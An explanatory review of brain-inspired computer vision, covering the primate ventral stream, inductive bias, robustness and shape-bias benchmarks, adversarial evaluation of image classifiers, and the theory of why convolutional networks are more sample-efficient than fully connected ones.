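# Biologically inspired machine learning in vision: what brain-like constraints do for generalisation and sample efficiency

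## The claim, and the background needed to judge it

Biologically inspired machine learning in vision builds features of animal visual systems into computer models that recognise images. Artificial neural networks have drawn on biology from the start. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such units could carry out simple calculations, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Researchers have since copied much more specific features, including the small local filters of the visual cortex, the sharp centre of the retina, the feedback connections between brain areas and the blurred vision of newborns.

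People who build vision models with brain-like constraints usually claim that the constraints improve both out-of-distribution generalisation and sample efficiency. Out-of-distribution generalisation is performance on images that differ systematically from the training images, as when a model trained on clear photographs has to recognise objects in fog or in pencil drawings. Sample efficiency is how few training examples a model needs to reach a given level of performance. A model can improve on one without improving on the other. For example, a model that filters out camera noise may do better on noisy pictures but still need as many training images, and a model that learns quickly from a handful of photographs may still fail on drawings.

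### From the eye to the inferior temporal cortex

Vision starts in the retina, where light-sensitive cells convert light into electrical signals. *The importance of visual features in generic vs. specialized object recognition* describes how the retina samples the scene finely at its centre, the fovea, and coarsely towards the edges. The optic nerve carries the signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, which passes them to V1, the first cortical area for vision, at the back of the head. V1 preserves the layout of the retina, so neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Each cell has a receptive field, the region of the scene that can affect its activity, and many V1 cells respond best to an edge or line at one particular orientation.

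The signals then travel through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neuroscientists call this route the ventral stream and associate it with recognising objects. A separate dorsal stream runs to the parietal cortex and deals more with their location. Neurons further along the ventral stream respond best to more complex stimuli, from line segments in V1 to whole objects and faces at the front of IT. Their receptive fields are also larger. *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization* puts the growth at about 2.5 times per stage, which compounds to roughly sixteenfold over three stages.

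IT interests engineers because its activity is selective for an object's identity yet tolerant of changes in position, scale, pose and background, a combination described in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. For example, its activity still indicates a chair when the chair is upside down in a garden. IT carries this information within 150 milliseconds of an image's appearance, which *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* treats as support for mostly one-way processing from the eye upwards. The same paper points out that the ventral stream has about as many feedback connections as forward ones, so a one-way model leaves out much of the anatomy.

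### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training changes the weights.

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a greyscale image has 25 weights, however large the image is, whereas a unit with a separate connection to every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would have 50,176. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so their units depend on larger regions of the image, much as receptive fields widen along the ventral stream.

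A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, for example 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. In every layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much each patch should influence every other patch, then updates each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the rest. The design doesn't make adjacent patches matter more to each other than distant ones, so if nearness is useful, the network has to learn that from the training data.

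Engineers train both kinds of network in the same way. The weights start random. The network receives a batch of images and produces an answer for each, and a loss function, L, measures how far the answers are from the correct labels. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together and η is the step size. Training repeats this process many thousands of times. Self-supervised learning uses no labels, so the network learns a different task, such as predicting hidden parts of the image.

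### Inductive bias and the learning curve

A finite set of examples does not determine the right answer for a new case. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10 comes next, but a learner that can use any polynomial of degree four might answer 42. The formula 2x + c(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4), where x is the position in the sequence, gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for any value of c, because the second term is zero at the first four positions. At the fifth position it gives 10 + 24c, which is 42 when c is 4/3 and can be made any number by changing c. All of these curves fit the data equally well, so the learner needs something further to select one, such as a preference for straight lines.

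Such a preference for some solutions over others, present before the learner has seen the data, is called an inductive bias. Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for the combined effect of everything that makes two learners generalise differently from identical training data, including the architecture and the learning rule. Every learner has some bias, and the "no free lunch" theorem implies that none suits every problem, because for any learning method there is some distribution of data on which it does badly. A bias helps when it matches the structure of the data. For example, a CNN's shared filters suit photographs because a cat on the left of a picture looks much like a cat on the right. If the sequence in the puzzle had come from a degree-four polynomial, a learner that preferred straight lines would have given a wrong answer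 with great confidence.

The benefit of a bias also depends on the amount of training data, so measuring sample efficiency requires a curve of accuracy against training set size rather than a single score. The accuracies in this table are invented for illustration.

| Training images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 65% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 81% |

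At 1,000 images, Model A's accuracy is 30 percentage points higher than Model B's, but each tenfold increase in data adds 22 points to B's accuracy and only 10 to A's. The curves cross at about 316,000 images, so which model is more sample-efficient depends on the target accuracy. A needs fewer images than B to reach 59% (about 25,000 compared with 100,000) but more to reach 75% (1 million compared with about 530,000).

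A head start can also last. Suppose a model C starts at 25% and then gains 22 points per tenfold increase, just like B. It would match B at every point with about 35% of the images, so its advantage would amount to a fixed discount on data. An experiment with one small training set cannot distinguish A from C. Both beat B at 1,000 images, and only one of them still does at a million. (Real curves also flatten as accuracy approaches its ceiling, which makes extrapolation from small datasets riskier still.)

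### The case for biology

The case for brain-like constraints starts with how little practice people seem to need. A person can learn to recognise a new handwritten character from a single example, while MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, supplies 6,000 training images for each digit. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) also compares people and machines on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A deep Q-network, a program that combines a CNN with learning by trial and error, played for the equivalent of 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. An improved version eventually reached 83% of the gamer's score, but it had reached only 46% after 231 hours and less than 3.5% after two hours. Random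 play earns about 1.5%.

One reviewer objected that this comparison was unfair because the human player brings years of experience with related problems and the network begins with none. Lake and his co-authors agreed, and used the objection to argue that since people never start from scratch, machines should not either. This does not settle where the prior knowledge should come from. The ingredients they recommended, such as an infant's grasp of how solid objects move and of what other people are trying to do, come from cognitive psychology. Their evidence supports strong inductive biases in general, but does not specifically support an artificial retina or an imitation of V1.

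Zador argues from biology that much of what animals can do comes from brain wiring shaped by evolution, and that learning builds on this wiring. Monkeys raised without seeing faces, for example, prefer faces when they first encounter them, though they must still learn individual faces. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, which leaves almost no time for learning. Children have longer, but they receive few labelled examples. Engineers trained one system for answering questions about pictures on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs, and by Zador's rough count a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to receive as many. This comparison leaves out the unlabelled images a child sees, which are far more numerous than the labelled ones.

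The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador estimates that the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and that naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, or 6 × 10⁹ bits at two bits each, which is about 600,000 times too few. It must therefore encode compact rules for wiring. Zador calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck", and suggests that it favours rules general enough to work in many situations. The CNN is the classic example in artificial vision. It has a simple wiring constraint, inspired by the visual cortex, so the network does not have to learn the same filter separately at every position.

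Zador acknowledges, however, that evolution is also a kind of training. In an outer loop, natural selection adjusts the wiring rules over many generations, and in an inner loop, the individual learns. On this account, an animal's sample efficiency depends on its ancestors' vast experience. An engineer could supply the equivalent by designing the structure by hand, or by training a network on a very large dataset before adapting it to a new task with few examples. Zador conjectures that the compressed rules would generalise better than a full copy of trained weights, but he reports no experiment testing this.

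Zador also answers the familiar objection that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. He replies that a plane flies faster and farther than any bird but cannot dive into water to catch a fish, and that people want intelligent machines to have a similarly specialised set of human abilities. This reply has weakened with time. Zador wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and they have since passed that level without becoming much more like brains.

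Sinz and his colleagues most directly address generalisation to new kinds of images. They argue that artificial networks often rely on patterns that are informative only within the training data, whereas brains constantly generalise across drastic changes in sensory input. For example, a network might rely on the texture of an animal's fur and ignore the animal's shape. They propose using neuroscience to constrain networks' architecture and internal representations. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI has a problem with generalization* (2019) quotes their view that making networks larger or deeper is the wrong strategy and that "we need to add more bias to the class of [AI] models".

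The opposing view is that a large model, trained well on enough varied data, will learn whatever structure vision requires. On this view, built-in biological constraints help mainly when data are scarce and may get in the way later. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this pattern the "bitter lesson" of AI research. According to an essay listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page, many of the advances behind AI's recent success have moved away from neuroscience, and this will probably continue.

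### Three senses of "brain-like"

Different parts of the brain work differently, so calling a model "brain-like" is vague. Bavaresco (2026), in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, asks whether the term refers to the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, or to V1, which processes simple visual features. Even within vision, the term has at least three meanings.

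"Brain-like" can describe a model's architecture, its training data, or its learning rule or objective. The architecture is the units and how they connect, and brain-like examples include feedback connections between layers and filters that imitate V1. Training data can be brain-like even when the network is ordinary, as when researchers train it on video from a camera on a child's head. The learning rule is how the weights change, and the objective is what the changes are meant to achieve. Most models in this field are brain-like in one respect and conventional in the others. For example, a CNN trained on millions of labelled web photographs has a partly cortical architecture, but no animal learns to see from such data. The CNN also learns by backpropagation, and how the brain could implement that algorithm remains an open question.

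Keeping these meanings apart matters when explaining why a model does well. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* is an early example. It compared a deep network with recordings of human brain activity during object recognition, and found that the architecture alone produced some resemblance. But the network's layers matched the sequence of brain areas, early with early and late with late, only after training on a real-world categorisation task. A study that changed the architecture and the training data together could not have separated their effects.

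### How much neuroscience now reaches AI

In October 2026 The Transmitter published *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, the neuroscientist Renato Duarte's analysis of citations between the two fields. He found that the connection is real and growing stronger, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte judges that surprisingly little of the machinery behind AI's recent achievements comes from neuroscience.

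Two commentaries on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page dispute the view that neuroscience has had little influence on AI. One points to the rising absolute number of AI papers that draw on neuroscience. The other argues that citation graphs may underestimate the influence, because people, as well as papers, carried ideas between the fields. Citations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. An engineer can add a convolutional layer to a model without citing the physiology behind it, and a paper that cites a lot of neuroscience may describe a model that works no better than competing models.

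## How generalisation is tested, and where the tests mislead

Most tests of generalisation in vision start from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers train a model on these photographs and measure its accuracy on ordinary photographs it has not seen, called clean accuracy. They then test its out-of-distribution generalisation on altered or unusual images. Many comparisons use ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, as a standard reference model.

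### Damaged photographs, sketches and cartoons

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the usual test of robustness to common image corruptions. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of the validation set.

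The score compares the model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older CNN. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)],

where E(c,s) is the model's error rate at severity s and A(c,s) is AlexNet's. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

A model can lower its mean corruption error (mCE) by being more accurate in general. Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 40% on clean images to 70% in fog, and a newer model's rises from 20% to 50%. The newer model's corruption error is 50/70, or 71%, even though fog raised both error rates by 30 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but its mCE was 76.7%, only 23%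 below AlexNet's. Its relative mCE suggested that it was less robust than AlexNet.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions but allow other distortions, such as uniform noise. A model trained with uniform noise may improve only on the three noise tests, so the separate scores are more informative than their mean. Papers also differ in what they average. Some report mean accuracy, where higher is better, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) adds four corruptions to the original 15.

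Other test sets change the kind of picture. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings and toys of ImageNet objects, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in artistic styles so that surface texture no longer indicates the class. Models are usually scored by plain accuracy. Whether these sets are out-of-distribution depends on the training data. A model trained on billions of web images has probably seen many sketches, while one trained on ImageNet has seen few. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded models trained on extra data for this reason. They also found published scores that were not comparable because the test images were prepared differently, and they warn that even the choice of JPEG decoder can change a result.

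### Adversarial attacks and gradient masking

ImageNet-C measures average performance on damage that takes no account of the model. An adversarial attack looks for the worst case, the small change to an image that does most harm to one particular model. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works like training in reverse. It keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss L would change with each pixel, and moves the pixels to increase it:

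x ← P(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)).

Here x is the image, α is the step size, and P keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Another version limits the total change across the image. After many steps, researchers record how often the model still gives the right answer.

That figure is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that new defences often fall quickly to new attacks. A common reason is gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but the gradient doesn't lead the attack to them. For example, a model's first stage might round each pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. The model's accuracy under attack then equals its clean accuracy.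 But an attacker could remove the rounding stage, compute the changes on the rest of the model, and try them on the full model. Random noise inside a model can also weaken an attack, because the gradient differs from one pass to the next. Gradient masking is a reasonable suspicion with brain-like models, since real neurons are noisy and have firing thresholds, which these models may copy.

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to alter patches of noise until a group of CNNs classified them as human faces. They measured the alteration as the mean squared change (MSE) in pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, and estimated that the attack needed an MSE of 5,310 to succeed half the time. Replacing the noise with the most similar face photograph would have taken an MSE of about 1,880 and worked every time, so the attack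 had missed a much smaller change that worked. Whether or not masked gradients were the cause, an evaluator who looked only at the attack's success rate would have mistakenly called these networks robust.

An evaluator can check for the problem by running the attack for more steps, averaging the gradient over many random passes, replacing a rounding stage with a smooth function, or trying images that fooled a different network. The evaluator can also raise the limit on how much the attack may change each image. With no limit, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so if the model still scores well, the attack is broken.

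### Primates can be fooled too

Engineers who copy the brain to gain adversarial robustness assume that the brain is robust. Yuan and colleagues tested this assumption on macaques and people. They altered photographs of human faces to make them pass for monkey faces, keeping the mean squared error between the original and altered images to at most about 800. By comparison, replacing a human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces gives an error of about 2,800. Their most effective method on people used a CNN fitted to the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey's inferotemporal cortex. The CNN served as a rough model of the primate visual system, and its gradients could guide the attack.

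With the largest alteration, people classified 64% of these images as monkeys, even though they had up to four seconds to answer. With the most effective untargeted distortion, they did so for 14%. The responses of the monkeys' face neurons also shifted, but less. A classifier applied to those responses labelled 19% of the same kind of image as monkey faces, and 21% with the best alternative method.

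Primates still tolerated much larger changes than CNNs. To succeed half the time, this human-to-monkey change needed an estimated mean squared error of 750 for people and 2.1 for CNNs, or typical changes of about 27 and 1.4 brightness levels per pixel. Yuan and colleagues put the gap at over 100 times but think this is probably an overestimate, because they had exact gradients for the CNNs and only an approximate model of the brain. Images designed to fool CNNs had almost no effect on people or on monkey neurons.

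The two kinds of error may also not be equivalent. A change of 1.4 levels is practically invisible, so the picture still clearly shows a person. A change of 27 levels is easy to see, and someone who answers "monkey" may be responding to monkey-like features that the alteration added. The experiment shows that targeted changes can steer primate vision and provides evidence of a large difference in tolerance, but it does not give engineers a precise target for a brain-like model.

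### The cue-conflict test of shape bias

Supporters of brain-like models often cite shape bias as well as robustness. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced the standard test, which uses pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, using 16 everyday categories. The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

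shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

In an invented example, Model A gives 180 shape answers, 540 texture answers and 560 answers that match neither. Shape bias leaves out the answers that match neither, so Model A's is 180 / 720, or 25%. Model B gives 90 shape answers, 90 texture answers and 1,100 that match neither. Its shape bias is 90 / 180, or 50%, which is twice Model A's even though it recognised half as many shapes.

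Geirhos and colleagues measured a shape bias of 95.9% in people and 22.1% in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead, its shape bias rose to 81%. It also became more robust to almost every distortion they tested, but not to blur. They credited the gain to its shape-based representation, and many later researchers treated a higher shape bias as progress towards robust, human-like vision.

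The shape-bias score depends on how results are combined and which answers are permitted, and both can vary between papers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the category scores, which can differ from the score for all answers pooled. For example, if three categories have 9 shape answers out of 10, 2 out of 10 and 3 out of 30, the median is 20% and the pooled score is 28%. The permitted answers matter even more. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that ImageNet-trained CNNs averaged 4% correct on shape and 21% on texture when they could choose any of the 1,000 classes. With a restricted set of answers, the averages were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the restricted set.

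### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (September 2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raised three objections to the cue-conflict pictures and to how people's answers were collected. First, the supposed texture cue also carries colour and fragments of outline, so a "chair" answer to a boat with chair texture may rest on visible pieces of chair. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background while the shape occupies only part of the picture, so a CNN that adds up evidence from every position will receive more evidence for texture. Third, the human participants answered by clicking icons of each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

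Other experiments support the first two objections. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background and left the object unchanged. This raised shape-bias scores substantially across 86 models, by about as much as training on stylised images does. In Kim and colleagues' study of 88 people, participants agreed far less about the textures in the cue-conflict set than about the shapes (0.29 against 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and people are unlikely to classify an image by a texture they cannot identify.

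Burgert and colleagues also argue that a model's preference when cues conflict does not show what it relies on in an ordinary photograph. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written category names, with no icons.

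The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
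| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (a ViT trained on captioned images) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that depended mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy, but the standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62%, so much of the difference from people came from training. But EfficientNet kept only 24% despite a modern recipe.

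The two alterations were not equally severe, which weakens the comparison between 80% and 28%. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average after texture suppression fell to 62%, compared with 24% after local shape suppression, so texture matters more there than in the smaller test. The main results also count an answer only if the model gives it a probability above one half. Accepting the model's top answer instead raises ResNet-50's score from 28% to 36%. The comparison between people and models is more reliable because both saw the same pictures, although a ResNet-50 had already classified most of them with great confidence.

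Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture by statistics that stay the same across a region, and they allow small shapes inside it, so a picture of many bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of one bottle as local shape. Both accounts are consistent with a network that recognises objects from small, distinctive pieces and makes little use of how the pieces are arranged.

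Kim and colleagues have since replied to both sides. They agree that ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture, but say that the suppression method misses some low-level texture cues and still gives a ratio. In their test, each image carries either a shape or a texture, and the score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct class's rank among all the model's answers. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict set. This near balance may not hold for ordinary photographs, because they chose ten classes for their distinctive shapes and ten for their distinctive textures.

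A higher shape bias therefore cannot show by itself that a brain-like model has become better at recognising shapes, because the model may have become worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by storing networks' numbers at ever lower precision. As the networks deteriorated, their shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose, although separate scores for shape and texture both fell. Papers that base a claim on shape bias should at least report how many shape answers and how many texture answers were correct.

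### Does shape bias predict robustness?

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated shape bias from the effect of stylised training images. They trained the same small CNN on 20 ImageNet classes with various additions to the ordinary photographs. Every version reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table gives the number of shape answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures and the mean accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

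| Training images | Shape answers | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 64.7% |
| With edge drawings | 46 | 62.0% |
| With stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| With stylised edge drawings | 55 | 71.8% |
| With stylised edges blended into photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings quadrupled the shape answers but slightly reduced robustness. The most robust network gave only 22. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles made the networks robust by acting as data augmentation, and that the extra shape bias was a by-product. This undercuts Geirhos and colleagues' explanation of their result, though the gain in robustness was real.

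Gavrikov and Keuper similarly found that shape bias did not predict generalisation across their tests of 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. Shape bias fell steadily as clean accuracy rose. Among models without adversarial training, however, it was moderately associated with accuracy on sketches and other renditions, which is plausible because those pictures lack the original textures.

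Across 86 models of many designs, Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between shape bias and robustness to noise. The models also differed in architecture, size and training data, any of which could improve both scores. A more direct test of shape had a higher correlation with robustness, 0.81. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model must recognise both, so guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts. Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but barely changed this score. The new test better measures whether a model uses the arrangement of parts, but many of the top-scoring models had also learned from huge datasets, so the higher correlation does not show that sensitivity to arrangement causes robustness.

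### A checklist for a matched comparison

A matched comparison gives the brain-like model and the conventional model the same resources, so that the biological feature is the only important difference between them. Six things are worth checking in any reported gain.

- Data: both models should train on the same images with the same data augmentation. If a brain-like front end blurs its input, the rival should have a version trained on blurred images.
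- Compute: both should use the same total amount of calculation in training, including what the biological component adds.
- Parameters: both should have about the same number of adjustable weights.
- Tuning effort: the researchers should have tried as many settings for the rival as for their own model. ResNet-50's rise from 28% to 62% with a modern training recipe shows how much an old baseline can flatter a new design.
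- Seeds: each model needs several training runs from different random starting weights, with the spread reported. A one-point gain means little if repeated runs of the same model differ by a point.
- Clean accuracy: the models should be about equally accurate on undamaged images, as in Mummadi and colleagues' experiment. If they are not, the paper should report the loss from clean to altered images as well as the final score.

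## Local filters shared across the image: the convolutional network

The convolutional network (CNN) is the oldest brain-inspired structure in artificial vision and has the best-developed theory of sample efficiency. Mathematicians have proved that a CNN can learn some tasks from far fewer examples than a network without its structure. But part of that advantage comes from exact weight sharing, which has no known counterpart in the brain.

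### From the cat's visual cortex to the CNN

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals bars and edges. Many neurons preferred one orientation. The cells they called simple responded only to an edge at a particular place in the receptive field, while those they called complex tolerated small shifts. They proposed that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions, so it responds when any of them does. Simple and complex cells are still the best-understood neurons in V1, but Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) point out in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* that these cells' responses to natural images remain hard to predict.

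In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned the proposal into the Neocognitron, a network for recognising handwritten characters. It alternates layers of S-cells, which detect a feature at one place, with layers of C-cells, which respond if the feature appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood. Repeating this pair of layers produces units that respond to larger patterns and tolerate larger shifts. All the S-cells for one feature have the same weights. The network learned its features without labels.

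Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the shared local filters but trained them by backpropagation. Their 1989 network read handwritten postcode digits. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) traces modern deep CNNs back to the Neocognitron and LeCun's later LeNet, and treats the CNN victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition as evidence that built-in structure helps. The winner, AlexNet, also had far more labelled images and computing power than LeNet, so structure only partly explains its win.

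HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999, stayed closer to neuroscience. It too alternates simple and complex layers. According to *Improving VisNet for Object Recognition* (2025), the simple layers use Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular orientation and width, much as V1 cells do. The complex layers use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in a neighbourhood. For example, if four neighbouring edge detectors respond with 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the pooled response is 0.9. It stays at 0.9 if the edge moves one step and the responses become 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The original HMAX has fixed filters and learns nothing from images.

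### Which parts are biological

Local receptive fields, pooling over nearby positions and a hierarchy of increasingly complex features all have counterparts in the visual cortex, but exact weight sharing does not. Each neuron has its own synapses, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that copies a change in one neuron's synapses to all the neurons that detect the same feature elsewhere. The cortex still has detectors for each orientation across the visual field, so the resulting arrangement is roughly similar, though it arises by other means. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, calls weight sharing and feature maps "crude approximations" of the visual system's topography.

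Backpropagation is also hard to reconcile with biology. To calculate how an early weight affected the error, the algorithm passes error signals backwards through the same weights that carried signals forwards. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths.

### Why a fully connected network needs more data

Engineers long attributed the CNN's success to a better inductive bias, but this was hard to prove. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A wide enough one can compute anything a CNN can, by setting the distant connections to zero and making the remaining weights equal across positions. Any difference in sample efficiency must therefore come from the solutions that training finds. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than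 Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved such a difference for networks that start from Gaussian (bell-curve) random weights and learn by ordinary gradient descent.

Their proof relies on a property called orthogonal equivariance. An image with d pixels is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each pixel. Rotating this space does not turn the picture on its side. It mixes the pixel values, so each new "pixel" is a weighted sum of the old ones and the picture usually becomes unrecognisable. A training method is orthogonally equivariant if applying the same rotation to all the training and test images leaves its predictions unchanged. (Mirror reflections of the space count as well.)

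Gradient descent on a fully connected network has this property. A first-layer unit's weighted sum is w · x, for weights w and image x. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so if a rotation R changes x to Rx and w to Rw, the sum stays the same. Each training step adds a multiple of the image to w. On rotated images, it adds the same multiple of the rotated image, so the weights stay rotated by R throughout training. Gaussian random starting weights preserve the property because their distribution is the same in every direction.

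A fully connected network therefore learns as well from scrambled images as from intact ones. This is a weakness, because the network has no built-in bias towards treating neighbouring pixels as related. A CNN's small filters do depend on which pixels are neighbours.

Li and colleagues' warm-up example shows how the weakness increases the amount of training data needed. Every image has d pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that pixel. Suppose d is 4 and the network is trained on two images, (1, 0, 0, 0), labelled "plus", and (0, −1, 0, 0), labelled "minus". It must then classify (0, 0, 1, 0).

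For a given training set, an orthogonally equivariant method can base its prediction only on the inner products between the test image and the training images. To compute an inner product, you multiply corresponding pixels and add up the results. Here both inner products are zero, and they are also zero for the test image (0, 0, −1, 0), which has the opposite label. The method cannot distinguish the two test images, so on average it gets half of such cases wrong.

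With d/2 training examples, the nonzero pixel has appeared in at most half of the possible positions. At least half of the test images therefore have it in a new position, and the method misclassifies half of those, so its error rate is at least 25%. The error rate is higher if the training examples repeat positions, because more positions are then unseen. With 1,000 pixels and 500 random examples, about 61% of positions are unseen, and the error rate is at least 30%.

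A CNN can solve this task with a filter one pixel wide. The network multiplies every pixel by the same weight and adds up the results. If the weight is positive, the answer has the right sign wherever the nonzero pixel is. One labelled example is enough to determine that the weight should be positive.

The main theorem uses a harder task. Each image consists of 2d Gaussian random numbers, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the other d. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so an orthogonally equivariant method that can learn this rule must be able to learn every rotated version of it. Specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, or 499,500 when d is 1,000, and each label gives at most one bit of information about which version is correct. The number of examples needed therefore grows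 at least in proportion to d². For a suitable two-layer CNN, it depends on the required accuracy but not on d.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of this rule on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the label indicated which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Small CNNs with 10 filters in each hidden layer consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of units per layer, both on random noise and on photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

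### What the theorem does not cover

In the theorem, the label depends on a sum over each half of the image, not on which object the image shows, and the proof shows only that some CNN suits this rule. The theorem also compares CNNs with fully connected networks, which few engineers would now use on photographs. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so the theorem does not predict how it will compare with a CNN.

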